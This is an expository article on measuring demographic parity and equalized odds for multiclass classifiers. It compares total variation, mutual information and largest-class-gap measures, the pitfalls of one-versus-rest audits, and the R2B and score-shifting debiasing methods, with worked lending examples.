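# Demographic parity and equalized odds for classifiers with more than two outcomes: total-variation, mutual-information and other formulations

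## Demographic parity, equalized odds and how two distributions are compared

Demographic parity and equalized odds are statistical conditions for judging whether an automated decision system treats social groups alike. Demographic parity, often called statistical parity, holds when the system gives out each decision at the same rate in every group. Equalized odds holds when the rates match among people whose actual circumstances are the same, such as borrowers who would all repay. Machine learning researchers developed both conditions mainly for systems that answer yes or no, but many decisions of legal weight have more than two possible outcomes. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, mention credit tiers, triage levels and academic results.

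Extending demographic parity and equalized odds to three or more outcomes takes a line of algebra. Measuring how far a classifier falls short of them is harder, because the shortfall is now a list of numbers instead of one, and researchers disagree about how to reduce that list to something they can report or train against.

### Classifiers, classes and groups

A classifier is a function that predicts something unknown about a person from what is on record about them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, write the record as X, the unknown target (here, the true class) as Y, and the prediction (here, the predicted class) as Ŷ = f(X). A multiclass classifier puts each person in exactly one of K classes, with K at least three. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic such as sex or race, and a group G is the set of people who share one value of it. An analyst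 can combine several attributes into one by treating each combination of values as its own group. Barocas and colleagues warn that this is only a formal step and does not address the particular disadvantages of people who belong to several protected categories at once.

An auditor can check demographic parity with two columns of data, group and predicted class. Equalized odds also requires the true class. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call criteria of this kind "oblivious" because they ignore the features and the inner workings of the model. Auditors can therefore use them even when a company keeps its model secret. But Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations people might well judge differently can produce identical columns, in which case no oblivious test can tell them apart.

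### Two outcomes

Suppose a lender answers yes (1) or no (0). Demographic parity is the condition

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b) for all groups a and b.

When a lender can only approve or refuse, demographic parity depends on one number per group, the approval rate. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026) note in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* that the two probabilities add up to one, so the constraint on refusals repeats the constraint on approvals. If the lender approves 60% of one group and 70% of another, the approval and refusal gaps are both ten percentage points. Barocas and colleagues use the same two approval rates to give both a difference (0.10 in this case) and a ratio (0.86, which would pass the "80 percent rule" that comes up in discussions of disparate-impact law).

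Hardt and colleagues describe two well-known weaknesses of demographic parity, both taken from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). First, a lender can satisfy the condition by accepting qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Second, if repayment rates differ between groups, a lender who predicted every repayment correctly would violate demographic parity.

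Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds in response. For a yes/no classifier it reads

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equalized odds requires two rates to be the same in every group. The true positive rate (y = 1) is the share of people who get the loan among those who would repay it. The false positive rate (y = 0) is the share who get the loan among those who would default. Relaxed versions equalize only one of these rates. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group.

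Critics of equalized odds point out that when repayment rates differ between groups, the most accurate predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so enforcing equality can make predictions worse for some group than they had to be. Barocas and colleagues reply that unequal error rates at least show who is harmed by mistakes. They accept more of a different objection, that the recorded target may itself reflect past injustice. Equalizing error rates against a bad target does no good, though they add that the same is true of any supervised learning from that target.

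### Any number of outcomes

Both conditions can be stated more generally in terms of independence. Two variables are independent when knowing one does not change the probabilities for the other. Demographic parity requires the predicted class to be independent of the group, written Ŷ ⊥ G. Equalized odds requires the same independence among people with the same true class, written Ŷ ⊥ G | Y. Barocas and colleagues call the first criterion independence and the second separation.

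Nothing in either statement depends on how many classes there are. Hardt and colleagues in fact defined equalized odds as conditional independence from the start and remarked that it covers multiclass targets. They then gave most of their attention to the binary case, which they took to contain the main difficulties. Written out for K classes, demographic parity becomes

P(Ŷ = k | G = a) = P(Ŷ = k | G = b) for every class k,

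and equalized odds becomes

Equalized odds requires that P(Ŷ = k | G = a, Y = j) = P(Ŷ = k | G = b, Y = j) for every true class j and predicted class k.

Boubekraoui and colleagues call these the "general label" versions. They are practical because no one has to name a favourable class, which would be awkward when a system sorts people into types of treatment, for example. With two classes, the formulas reduce to the binary ones above.

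Having more classes means there are more rates to compare. The K rates in a group add up to one, so K − 1 of them are free. Demographic parity therefore compares three free rates per group when there are four classes, and one in the yes/no case. Equalized odds repeats the comparison for each true class, so it needs K(K − 1) rates per group, which is twelve for four classes and two in the yes/no case.

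### A lender with four tiers

The following example uses invented figures. A lender sorts applicants into four tiers: refused, small loan, standard loan and premium loan. The applicants fall into two equally large groups, A and B, and receive the tiers at these rates:

| Tier | Group A | Group B | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Small | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
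| Standard | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Premium | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

Demographic parity fails by the same amount in every tier. Members of A are more often refused or offered little, while members of B more often get the better loans. But the formal condition treats the tiers as unordered labels, so shuffling their names would not change the comparison.

The same figures can illustrate equalized odds if they describe only people who share one true class. Suppose all the applicants could repay at most a standard loan. The lender then puts 20% of them in the right tier in group A and 30% in group B, and wrongly refuses 40% in A and 30% in B. A full check of equalized odds would need a similar pair of columns for each of the other three true classes.

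If the table gives the true tiers of all applicants and the lender assigns every applicant to the correct tier, equalized odds holds, but demographic parity fails by exactly the gaps in the table.

### Total variation

Total variation (TV) adds up the gaps in all the classes and halves the result. For two distributions P and Q over the same classes,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ |P(k) − Q(k)|.

Halving the sum corrects for double counting, since any excess in one class is matched by an equal deficit across the others. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no class is assigned to members of both groups. For the lender, TV is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20.

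TV is also the largest gap between A and B on any single class or combination of classes. The combination with the largest gap contains every class that A receives more often than B, a construction that Dwork and colleagues use in one of their proofs. Here those classes are refused and small, which together cover 70% of A and 50% of B. That gap is 0.20, although no single tier has a gap above 0.10. The lender would have to move 20 of every 100 applicants in A to another tier to make the two columns match. With only two classes, TV is the difference in approval rates.

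Total variation (TV) was used early in the subject. Dwork and colleagues defined statistical parity "up to bias ε" as a TV of at most ε, for any finite set of outcomes. One of their motivating cases was an advertising network, reported on by the Wall Street Journal in 2010, that assigned website visitors to one of 66 market segments. Capital One used the segment to decide which credit card to show them. The concern was steering, the illegal practice of guiding minority customers toward worse offers. A limit on TV helps here because it also limits the gap between groups however the outcomes are later merged. If the TV is 0.20, no way of merging outcomes can produce a gap larger than 0.20.

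Dwork and colleagues also state a companion result that if a person's outcome is known to lie in a given set, the probabilities that the person belongs to each of the two groups differ by at most ε. The lender's figures contradict this. Out of 100 applicants from each group, 10 from A and 20 from B get a premium loan, so a premium customer belongs to A with probability 1/3 and to B with probability 2/3. The difference is 0.33, well over 0.20. For two equally large groups, TV instead determines the average accuracy of guessing a person's group from their outcome. Someone who sees each applicant's tier and names the likelier group will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

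### Mutual information

Mutual information (MI) measures how much the predicted class reveals about the group. Its starting point is entropy, a measure of uncertainty: H(G) = −Σ P(g) ln P(g), summed over the groups. MI is the drop in entropy once the predicted class is known,

I(G; Ŷ) = H(G) − H(G | Ŷ).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *INFOFAIR*, set out the link to fairness: MI is zero if and only if the two variables are independent, so zero MI and demographic parity are the same condition. An equivalent formula, which Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, adopt as a template for several fairness criteria, compares the joint probabilities with what independence would predict:

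I(G; Ŷ) = Σ P(g, k) ln [ P(g, k) / (P(g) P(k)) ],

where the sum runs over all groups g and classes k.

MI equals the average divergence of each group's distribution from the pooled one, with each group weighted by its share of the applicants. This average is the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence, and *FR-Train* (2020), a method for fair and robust training, relies on the same identity. The identity gives the lender a shortcut for calculating MI, which takes three steps.

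1. Pool the groups. Since they are equally large, the overall rates are the midpoints: 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15.
2. For each group, multiply each rate by the logarithm of its ratio to the pooled rate, and add. Group A gives 0.40 ln(0.40/0.35) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.25) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.25) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.15) ≈ 0.0229. Group B gives about 0.0214.
3. Average the two results, which yields about 0.022 nats, or 0.032 bits.

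The initial uncertainty about an applicant's group was ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, and knowing the applicant's tier removes around 3% of it. This looks much milder than a TV of 0.20 because the two measures use different scales, and the inequalities that connect them are too loose to convert one number into the other.

The two measures also weight the tiers differently. Each tier adds 0.05 to the TV, but the premium tier adds 0.0085 nats to the MI and the refused tier only 0.0036, because a gap of 0.10 is larger relative to the premium tier's pooled rate of 0.15 than to the refused tier's 0.35. The MI also depends on the sizes of the groups. If B made up a tenth of the applicants instead of half, the same rates would give an MI of about 0.008 nats, while the TV would stay at 0.20.

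For equalized odds the corresponding quantity is conditional mutual information. It is the MI within each true class, averaged over the classes according to how common they are:

I(G; Ŷ | Y) = Σⱼ P(Y = j) · I(G; Ŷ | Y = j).

Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint*, write equalized odds as the requirement that this average be zero. The average is easy to confuse with the value inside one class, and Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, use separate symbols for the two. Suppose again that the lender's table describes only applicants whose true tier is standard, with A and B equally numerous among them. Within that class the MI is 0.022 nats. If a quarter of all applicants belong to the class and the other three true classes show no disparity, the conditional MI is about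 0.0055 nats. Averaging can thus make a serious failure in one class look small. Monnier and colleagues let the user choose the weights, so such a class can be given more weight than its frequency would give it.

TV, MI and the largest class gap, which Grazioso and colleagues prefer, are all zero exactly when the groups' rates agree in every class, so they define perfect parity the same way but measure departures from it differently. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) lists rival approaches to measuring these departures, from class-by-class rates to optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

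## Reducing several outcomes to two: a 2026 test of one-versus-rest audits

An auditor who has several classes and a yes/no metric can merge the classes into two. Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2024), in *Toward a Responsible Fairness Analysis*, describe this as the usual workaround in user modeling, the prediction of people's traits from their online behavior. The choice of which classes to merge can be arbitrary, as their own data sets show. For shoppers on Alibaba, they merged the middle and high spending levels. For a Slovak social network, whose fields of work had only unexplained labels, they set the largest field against all the others. For basketball players, they separated the top salary band from the rest. All three are one-versus-rest reductions, which keep one class and merge the others.

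Commercial audit tools also start from two outcomes. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify offers eleven bias metrics for trained models. AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* defines them for one positive and one negative outcome, but describes the framework as "usually extensible" to more categories. The tool has one measure that covers every class, which AWS's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS)* illustrates with college applicants. In one group, 40% are rejected, 40% waitlisted and 20% accepted. In the other, the shares are 20%, 10% and 70%. The score is the largest difference between the groups in any class, which here is 0.5, for acceptances.

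Merging groups of people carries a similar risk. Purificato and colleagues computed how often a model predicted at least middling spending for each of seven age groups on Alibaba, then combined the groups into two. One merged group had a reported rate of 0.887 but included an age group with a rate of 0.81, while the other had a reported rate of 0.797 but included an age group with a rate of 0.89. The reported figures match unweighted averages of the age groups' rates. Weighting by the group sizes in the same article would give merged rates of about 0.88 and 0.87, so most of the apparent gap comes from averaging without regard to group size.

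### The experiment

Grazioso and colleagues measured how much merging classes distorts an audit. A developer can merge the classes before training and build a yes/no classifier, or train on all the classes and leave the merging to the audit. The researchers compared both approaches with a "native" score, the largest difference between any two groups over all the classes. The pre-training gap is the yes/no classifier's score minus the native score, and the post-hoc gap is the score from merging at the audit minus the native score. A negative gap means that merging understates the disparity.

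Grazioso and colleagues used two data sets. Researchers normally use the first, Adult, a collection of 48,842 US census records, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Grazioso and colleagues split the lower earners by education to obtain three classes: low income with less education (39% of people), low income with more education (36%) and high income (25%). They removed the education columns from the inputs so that the model could not read the answer directly from them. The second data set records whether students dropped out (32%), were still enrolled (18%) or graduated (50%).

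The classifiers were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Grazioso and colleagues tested them with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. Each score is the average over the ten tests. The table gives the results for Adult by sex, and for students by the four combinations of gender and international status.

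| Class kept apart | Parity, merged before training | Parity, merged at audit | Equalized odds, merged before training | Equalized odds, merged at audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: low income, less education | 0.0236 | 0.0487 | 0.0696 | 0.0914 |
| Adult: low income, more education | 0.3449 | 0.3228 | 0.3361 | 0.3342 |
| Adult: high income | 0.2611 | 0.2741 | 0.1564 | 0.1778 |
| Adult: no merging (native) | – | 0.3228 | – | 0.3342 |
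| Students: dropout | 0.3208 | 0.3922 | 0.3263 | 0.4313 |
| Students: enrolled | 0.2380 | 0.2664 | 0.5573 | 0.4456 |
| Students: graduate | 0.4537 | 0.4140 | 0.4794 | 0.3979 |
| Students: no merging (native) | – | 0.4837 | – | 0.6139 |

An auditor who looked only at the first class in the Adult dataset would report a demographic parity gap of 0.0487 for a classifier whose native multiclass score is 0.3228. Grazioso and colleagues conclude that one-versus-rest reductions are unreliable for fairness audits and that auditors should use native multiclass metrics. The table supports a narrower conclusion, which differs between the two fairness conditions.

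### Demographic parity

Merging all classes but one does not change how often a classifier assigns that one class. If it puts 30% of a group in the high-income class, it still does so after the auditor merges the other classes into "not high income". The one-versus-rest parity score for a class is therefore that class's gap. The native score is the largest of these gaps, so no one-versus-rest score on the same predictions can exceed it, and an auditor who checks every class and reports the worst score is reporting the native score.

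The Adult figures confirm this. Comparing the second class with the other two combined gives a gap of 0.3228, exactly the native score. The gaps for the other two classes, 0.0487 and 0.2741, add up to the same number because the differences between two groups sum to zero over the classes, so the largest of three gaps equals the other two combined. The distortion comes from auditing only one class. Grazioso and colleagues warn that nobody knows in advance which class has the largest gap, which is a good reason to check them all.

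In the student data, the largest merged score is 0.4140, well below the native score of 0.4837. They differ because the merged scores are averaged across tests before the largest is chosen, while the native score takes the worst class in each test and then averages. For example, if two classes have gaps of 0.5 and 0.3 in one test and 0.3 and 0.5 in the next, the native score averages 0.5, but each class averages only 0.4. Taking the largest merged score within each test before averaging removes the discrepancy.

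The worst class varies most from test to test when a group is small, and the shortfalls also tend to be larger then. On the original data, checking every class recovers the native score exactly for Adult by sex, Adult by race and students by gender. It falls short by 0.007 for Adult by sex and race together, where the smallest group is 6.2% of the people, and by 0.035 for students by international status, where the smallest group is 2.5%. For students by international status and gender together, the smallest group is international men, at 0.68% of the students, and the shortfall is 0.070.

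The pre-training gap means something different because it compares two separately trained models. On Adult, the yes/no classifier for the second class scored 0.3449, above the native three-class model's 0.3228. It can score higher because it is a new classifier that makes its own decisions. 0.3449 is the actual disparity if the yes/no classifier is the one that will be used, but an auditor who wants to assess the three-class model needs to test that model instead.

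Merging can also overstate disparities in accuracy. When Grazioso and colleagues merged the outcomes at the audit into high income against the rest, the difference in accuracy between the sexes was 0.1248, compared with 0.0368 without merging. The two figures measure different things, because confusing the two low-income classes no longer counts as a mistake after merging. This changes each group's accuracy by a different amount.

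### Equalized odds

The objection to merging is much stronger for equalized odds, which compares people with the same true class, because a one-versus-rest audit merges true classes as well as predicted ones. An invented example of a lender with three tiers shows what this can hide. In each of two groups, a third of the applicants truly belong in each tier. The rows give the true tier and the columns give the lender's decision.

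| True tier | A: refused | A: standard | A: premium | B: refused | B: standard | B: premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Standard | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Premium | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Among applicants who merit a standard loan, the lender refuses nobody in A and 20% in B, so equalized odds fails, with a native score of 0.20. The audit of refusal against the rest finds no difference, because in both groups the lender refuses 80% of applicants who merit refusal and 10% of those who merit some loan. The wrongly refused applicants all merit a premium loan in A and a standard loan in B. The same thing happens with the other two tiers, so all three one-versus-rest audits give a score of zero. Comparing only the shares of correct decisions, the weaker condition that Grazioso and colleagues call diagonal equality, would not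 detect the violation either.

Merging outcomes can also create an apparent violation of equalized odds where none exists. Suppose the lender treats both groups according to A's half of the table, so that equalized odds holds exactly. Among applicants who merit a loan, three quarters in A merit a standard loan and one quarter a premium loan, while in B the shares are reversed. The lender wrongly refuses 20% of applicants who merit a premium loan and none of those who merit a standard loan. After merging, the wrongful refusal rate is 5% in A and 15% in B, a gap of 0.10 that reflects only the different mix of applicants.

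In all nine comparisons that Grazioso and colleagues report, merging outcomes at the audit never gave a higher equalized odds score than the native one. Merging understated the score most when students were grouped by gender and international status and the researchers had added synthetic records to the training data to balance the groups. In that case, the native score was 0.9003, and the score for dropout against the rest was 0.5033. The size of the native score calls for caution because a few international men in each test can swing a rate from near 0 to near 1.

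The auditor can avoid the loss by merging only the predictions and keeping the true classes separate. The auditor compares refusals with all other decisions among people who merit refusal, then among those who merit a standard loan, and so on. Repeating this for every predicted class covers each entry in the two confusion matrices, and the largest difference is the native score. This takes K² yes/no comparisons instead of K.

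### What EU law requires

A company that audits its own system has an interest in which classes it merges, and Grazioso and colleagues point out that EU law leaves this choice open. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and document the work, but it does not specify which metrics or set of labels to use. In the researchers' reading, a provider could formally meet the requirement by assessing a system with many outcomes as if it had only two. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed high-risk areas.

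The choice also matters in court. Under EU non-discrimination law, statistical evidence of a disparity can support a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the defendant must then disprove. Depending on the choice, the gap for the same Adult classifier can be 0.05 or 0.32, and these are very different evidence. Grazioso and colleagues therefore treat merging as a normative decision about what to compare people on. They suggest that providers document the choice of metric, and note that the Act already requires providers to record their assumptions about what their data measure.

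### Correcting one class at a time

Reduction to yes/no problems has a better record for removing disparities. Alabdulmohsin, Schrouff and Koyejo (2022), in *A Reduction to Binary Approach for Debiasing Multiclass Datasets*, adjust the labels in the data before training a model. Each person starts with a score for every class, usually 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The method, R2B, searches for the new scores closest to the old ones, in squared distance, under two constraints. The average score for each class may differ between groups by at most a chosen tolerance ε, and each person's scores must be non-negative and add up to one.

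Debiasing the classes one by one and then rescaling can fail, even though the first constraint applies to each class separately. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show why with an example of three people, in which persons 1 and 3 belong to one group and person 2 to the other.

| | Original scores | After debiasing each class | After rescaling to sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | ½, ½, 0 | 1, ½, 0 | ⅔, ⅓, 0 |
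| Person 2 | 1, 0, 0 | ½, ¼, ½ | ⅖, ⅕, ⅖ |
| Person 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Largest class gap | 0.75 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the middle column, the average scores of persons 1 and 3 equal the scores of person 2, so the groups match. But persons 1 and 2 each have scores that add up to more than one. Dividing each person's scores by their total shrinks them by different amounts, which brings back a gap of 0.10 between the groups. An audit avoids this problem because the predictions it examines already add up to one for each person.

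R2B repeats the two operations and carries the correction forward, using a standard optimization technique called the alternating direction method of multipliers. Each round has three steps:

1. Debias each class separately, as a yes/no problem, keeping its scores close to a set of target values. The problems for different classes can run in parallel.
2. Add up each person's new scores and spread any excess or shortfall over one equally across the classes.
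3. Add the amount by which step 2 moved each score to a running total, and use that total to shift the targets for the next round.

The two versions of the scores, one with matching group averages and one with the correct sums, converge. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that the process reaches the best solution under the constraints, and in their experiments 50 to 100 rounds were enough.

Fair labels do not guarantee a fair classifier, so a second result bounds the disparity of a model trained on them. With K classes, R groups and n₀ people in the smallest group, the largest class gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

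ε + 2t + 4d + 2√( ln(2KR/δ) / 2n₀ ).

Here t is the largest difference, over classes and groups, between the model's average score and the average debiased label, and d is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily models of that type can fit random noise. The published formula has 2d and a single square root, but the proof compares two groups, each with its own estimation error, which doubles both terms. With either formula, the bound is useful only if every group is large and the model fits the debiased labels well without memorizing them.

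Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared R2B with two baselines. One debiases the classes independently and normalizes the scores once. The other leaves the labels unchanged and adjusts each input feature so that its distribution matches across groups. The tests used Adult, this time to predict 16 levels of education; COCO, photographs of 80 kinds of object, grouped by whether the caption mentions a man or a woman; and images of 27 skin conditions. In some runs the researchers added bias by overwriting the label with the person's sex half the time. The table shows the gap between groups in the models' average scores, in percentage points, for the class where it is largest. The first baseline's results come from stopping R2B after one round.

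| Data | No debiasing | Features adjusted | Classes debiased independently | R2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Adult, nearest neighbors | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Adult with added bias, random forest | 22.8 | 9.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Adult with added bias, nearest neighbors | 26.5 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| COCO | 2.6 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| COCO with added bias | 4.0 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
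| Skin conditions | 11.1 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

Independent debiasing did surprisingly well. It matched R2B within the margin of error on COCO and the skin images, though R2B was more accurate on COCO with added bias (48.1% against 43.8%). R2B had a clear advantage on Adult with added bias. Adjusting the features gave erratic results, but it beat R2B in the first row while losing 1.5 points of accuracy. That result contradicts the paper's summary that R2B did at least as well as the baselines in every experiment.

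Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest why the simpler approach can work. If debiasing each class acts like adding random noise with an average of zero, some people's scores will add up to more than one and others' to less. In a large group these errors nearly cancel, so normalizing barely moves the group's averages. In the three-person example they cannot cancel, because no total is below one. The approach also failed in one test on synthetic data, where independent debiasing brought the gap in the training labels below 0.01 but normalizing pushed it back above 0.22. A developer can try the simple approach first, provided they measure the gap again after normalizing.

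R2B handles demographic parity but not equalized odds, because it works on labels before any model exists, when there are no prediction errors to equalize. Debiasing did not noticeably widen the differences in error between groups on the original data sets, but on Adult with added bias, the difference between the groups' losses rose from 7.6 to 49.8 for the random forest.

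## Matching the rate of every class: Denis and colleagues on demographic parity

Post-processing changes only how a trained model's outputs become decisions, whereas R2B changes the labels before training. In *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021) worked out which multiclass classifier makes the fewest errors while satisfying demographic parity, and how to approximate it by correcting the score of each class. One of their motivating cases is a hiring tool that rated candidates from one to five stars and favored men for software jobs. The first version of the method handles two groups, and the journal version, *Fairness guarantees in multi-class classification with demographic parity* (Denis, Elie and colleagues, 2024), extends it to more.

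### A limit on the largest class gap

Denis and colleagues measure a classifier's unfairness by its largest class gap, U, which is also the native parity score in Grazioso and colleagues' audits. They call a classifier ε-fair if U is at most ε, so ε = 0 means exact demographic parity. The four-tier lender has U = 0.10. Denis and colleagues mention summing the gaps as an alternative, but chose the maximum because it makes fairness simpler to evaluate in experiments.

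They admit that no particular value of ε has a convincing interpretation. Some practitioners tolerate 0.2, which the paper links to the 80 percent rule, but that rule concerns a ratio and U is a difference. The lender's rates for premium loans, 10% in A and 20% in B, differ by only 0.1, but their ratio is 0.5, well below the 0.8 that the rule requires.

### Deriving the best classifier

Let pₖ(x) be the probability that a person's true class is k, given their record x and their group. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate classifier picks the class with the highest pₖ(x). Let Dₖ be the rate at which the classifier predicts class k in group A minus the rate in group B, and let π_A and π_B be the groups' shares of the population. The fairness requirement changes the problem to minimizing the error rate P(Ŷ ≠ Y) while keeping every Dₖ between −ε and ε. The solution takes four steps.

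1. Put a price on breaking each limit. Every class has two limits, Dₖ ≤ ε and −Dₖ ≤ ε, so it gets two non-negative multipliers, uₖ and vₖ. The quantity to minimize becomes P(Ŷ ≠ Y) + Σ uₖ(Dₖ − ε) + Σ vₖ(−Dₖ − ε).
2. Combine the two prices. With cₖ = uₖ − vₖ, the expression simplifies to P(Ŷ ≠ Y) + Σ cₖDₖ − ε Σ (uₖ + vₖ). A positive cₖ discourages giving class k to members of A and encourages giving it to members of B.
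3. Decide person by person. For fixed prices, giving class k to someone in A improves the total in proportion to π_A pₖ(x) − cₖ, and for someone in B the figure is π_B pₖ(x) + cₖ. One person's decision does not affect another's, so the best rule takes the highest value for each person. Dividing by the group's share gives the final form: in A, choose the class with the highest pₖ(x) − cₖ/π_A, and in B, the class with the highest pₖ(x) + cₖ/π_B.
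4. Find the prices. They minimize the convex function H = E_A[maxₖ(π_A pₖ − cₖ)] + E_B[maxₖ(π_B pₖ + cₖ)] + ε Σ (uₖ + vₖ), where E_A and E_B are averages over the members of each group. If uₖ is above zero at the minimum, the slope of H in that direction must be zero, and this works out to Dₖ = ε. In the same way, a positive vₖ means Dₖ = −ε.

Denis (2025), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification and regression*, gives a short version of this argument for exact parity. Step 4 also shows that either the unconstrained classifier is already within ε of parity and the constraint changes nothing, or the best classifier's largest gap is exactly ε.

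The proof assumes that, within each group, the difference between any two class scores has a continuous distribution. If 5% of a group had the same scores, a tiny change in the adjustment to a class's score could move all of them into or out of that class at once, making its rate jump past the target.

### The same scores in two groups

Suppose the lender's groups are equally large and the prices come out as 0.03 for refusal, 0.02 for a small loan, −0.02 for a standard loan and −0.03 for a premium loan. (These figures are invented.) Dividing by a share of one half doubles them. Two applicants, one from each group, have the same original scores:

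| Tier | Original score | After the shift in A | After the shift in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Small | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Standard | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Premium | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Without the shift, both applicants would have been refused; with it, the one from A gets a standard loan and the one from B is still refused. The lender's chance of being right about the first applicant drops from 0.36 to 0.30, a small loss because the two scores were close. In A, the shifts turn a refusal into a standard loan only if the two scores were within 0.10 of each other, so the method reaches parity by changing the decisions the model was least sure of.

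Dividing by group share gives smaller groups larger shifts. If B made up a tenth of the applicants, its shifts would be nine times as large as A's. Changing the same share of decisions in a small group as in a large one moves the group's rates just as far but adds less to the overall error rate, so reclassifying members of the smaller group closes a gap with the least added error.

### Fitting the shifts to data

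In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so Denis and colleagues plug in estimates:

1. Train any model that outputs class probabilities on labeled data. Random forests and logistic regression both work.
2. Add a small random number to every score, drawn uniformly between 0 and, in their experiments, 0.00001. This breaks ties, which random forests produce often.
3. Take a second set of people whose groups and records are known but whose true classes need not be. Estimate the groups' shares from it, and find the prices that minimize H with averages over these people in place of E_A and E_B.
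4. Classify each new person by the highest shifted score for their group.

Step 3 needs no labels because demographic parity involves only predictions and groups. A bank could fit the shifts on recent applicants before it learns who repaid. The maximum in H has corners that gradient methods handle badly, so Denis and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation, which they found accurate enough.

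The second data set must be separate from the first. When Denis and colleagues fitted the shifts on the training data, the adjusted model could be less fair than the unadjusted one. A model's predicted probabilities tend to be too extreme for people in its training data, so shifts that balance the rates for them do not balance the rates for other people.

### What the guarantee covers

With N unlabeled people, the expected largest class gap of the fitted classifier is at most ε + C/√N, where C depends only on the number of classes and the groups' shares. This guarantee, which Denis and colleagues call distribution-free, holds for any population and however bad the estimated scores are. A separate bound on accuracy does depend on how close the scores are to the true probabilities.

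Although the guarantee is distribution-free, the unlabeled people must be a random sample of the population the classifier will be used on. The classifier must also receive each person's group as an input, since the shifts have opposite signs in A and B. Denis and colleagues list prediction without the group as an extension, and other researchers have derived optimal classifiers for that case and for other criteria.

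The guarantee is also weak at ordinary sample sizes. A companion result holds with high probability instead of on average, and its proof allows an excess over ε of

K√( 2 ln(4K/δ) / n ) + 2(K − 1)/n,

where n is the number of unlabeled people in the smaller group and the chance of failure is at most (K + 2)δ. For four classes, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 0.49, which rules out very little. It takes about 100,000 people in the smaller group to bring it just below 0.05. The method may do much better than this worst case, but a developer has to measure the gap on fresh data to find out.

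### Experiments

Denis and colleagues first used synthetic data in which a parameter p controls the bias. One group makes up a share p of the people in the first half of the classes and 1 − p in the second half. At p = 0.5 the classes and groups are unrelated, and at p = 1 the class determines the group. Each run had 600 examples per class, with 60% for training, 20% for fitting the shifts and 20% for testing. The results are averages over 30 runs.

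The main comparison was with a method that equalizes the distribution of each class's score between the groups, which does not guarantee equal decisions. Suppose that in both groups half the people score 0.6 for a small loan and half 0.2, while half score 0.5 for a standard loan and half 0.1, and no other tier scores above zero. If the same people have both high scores in group A, the small loan scores highest for everyone in that group. If everyone in group B has one high score and one low score, the small loan scores highest for only half the group. In the synthetic tests, shifting the scores gave the smallest gaps, most clearly at p = 0.9 and 0.95, but also the lowest accuracy. It also made the adjusted scores harder to interpret, because the two groups' score distributions remained visibly different.

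The real data sets covered violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, grouped by the percentage of Black residents; the grades of 20,649 law students, white or non-white; the quality of 6,497 wines, red or white; and the contraceptive choices of Indonesian women, Muslim or not. The table shows accuracy followed by unfairness for random forests. Some unfairness figures exceed 1, so the figures must be sums of the gaps over all classes, and halving them gives the total variation.

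| Data | Classes | Unadjusted | Score distributions equalized | Scores shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 7 | 0.37 / 1.02 | 0.34 / 0.67 | 0.30 / 0.33 |
| Law | 4 | 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.39 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.07 |
| Wine | 5 | 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.66 / 0.09 | 0.66 / 0.08 |
| Contraception | 3 | 0.55 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.21 | 0.55 / 0.22 |

On the law data, a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes with straight boundaries) went from 0.97 to 0.04 and lost one percentage point of accuracy. Accuracy fell most on the crime data, where all four types of model started between 34% and 37% and lost six or seven points.

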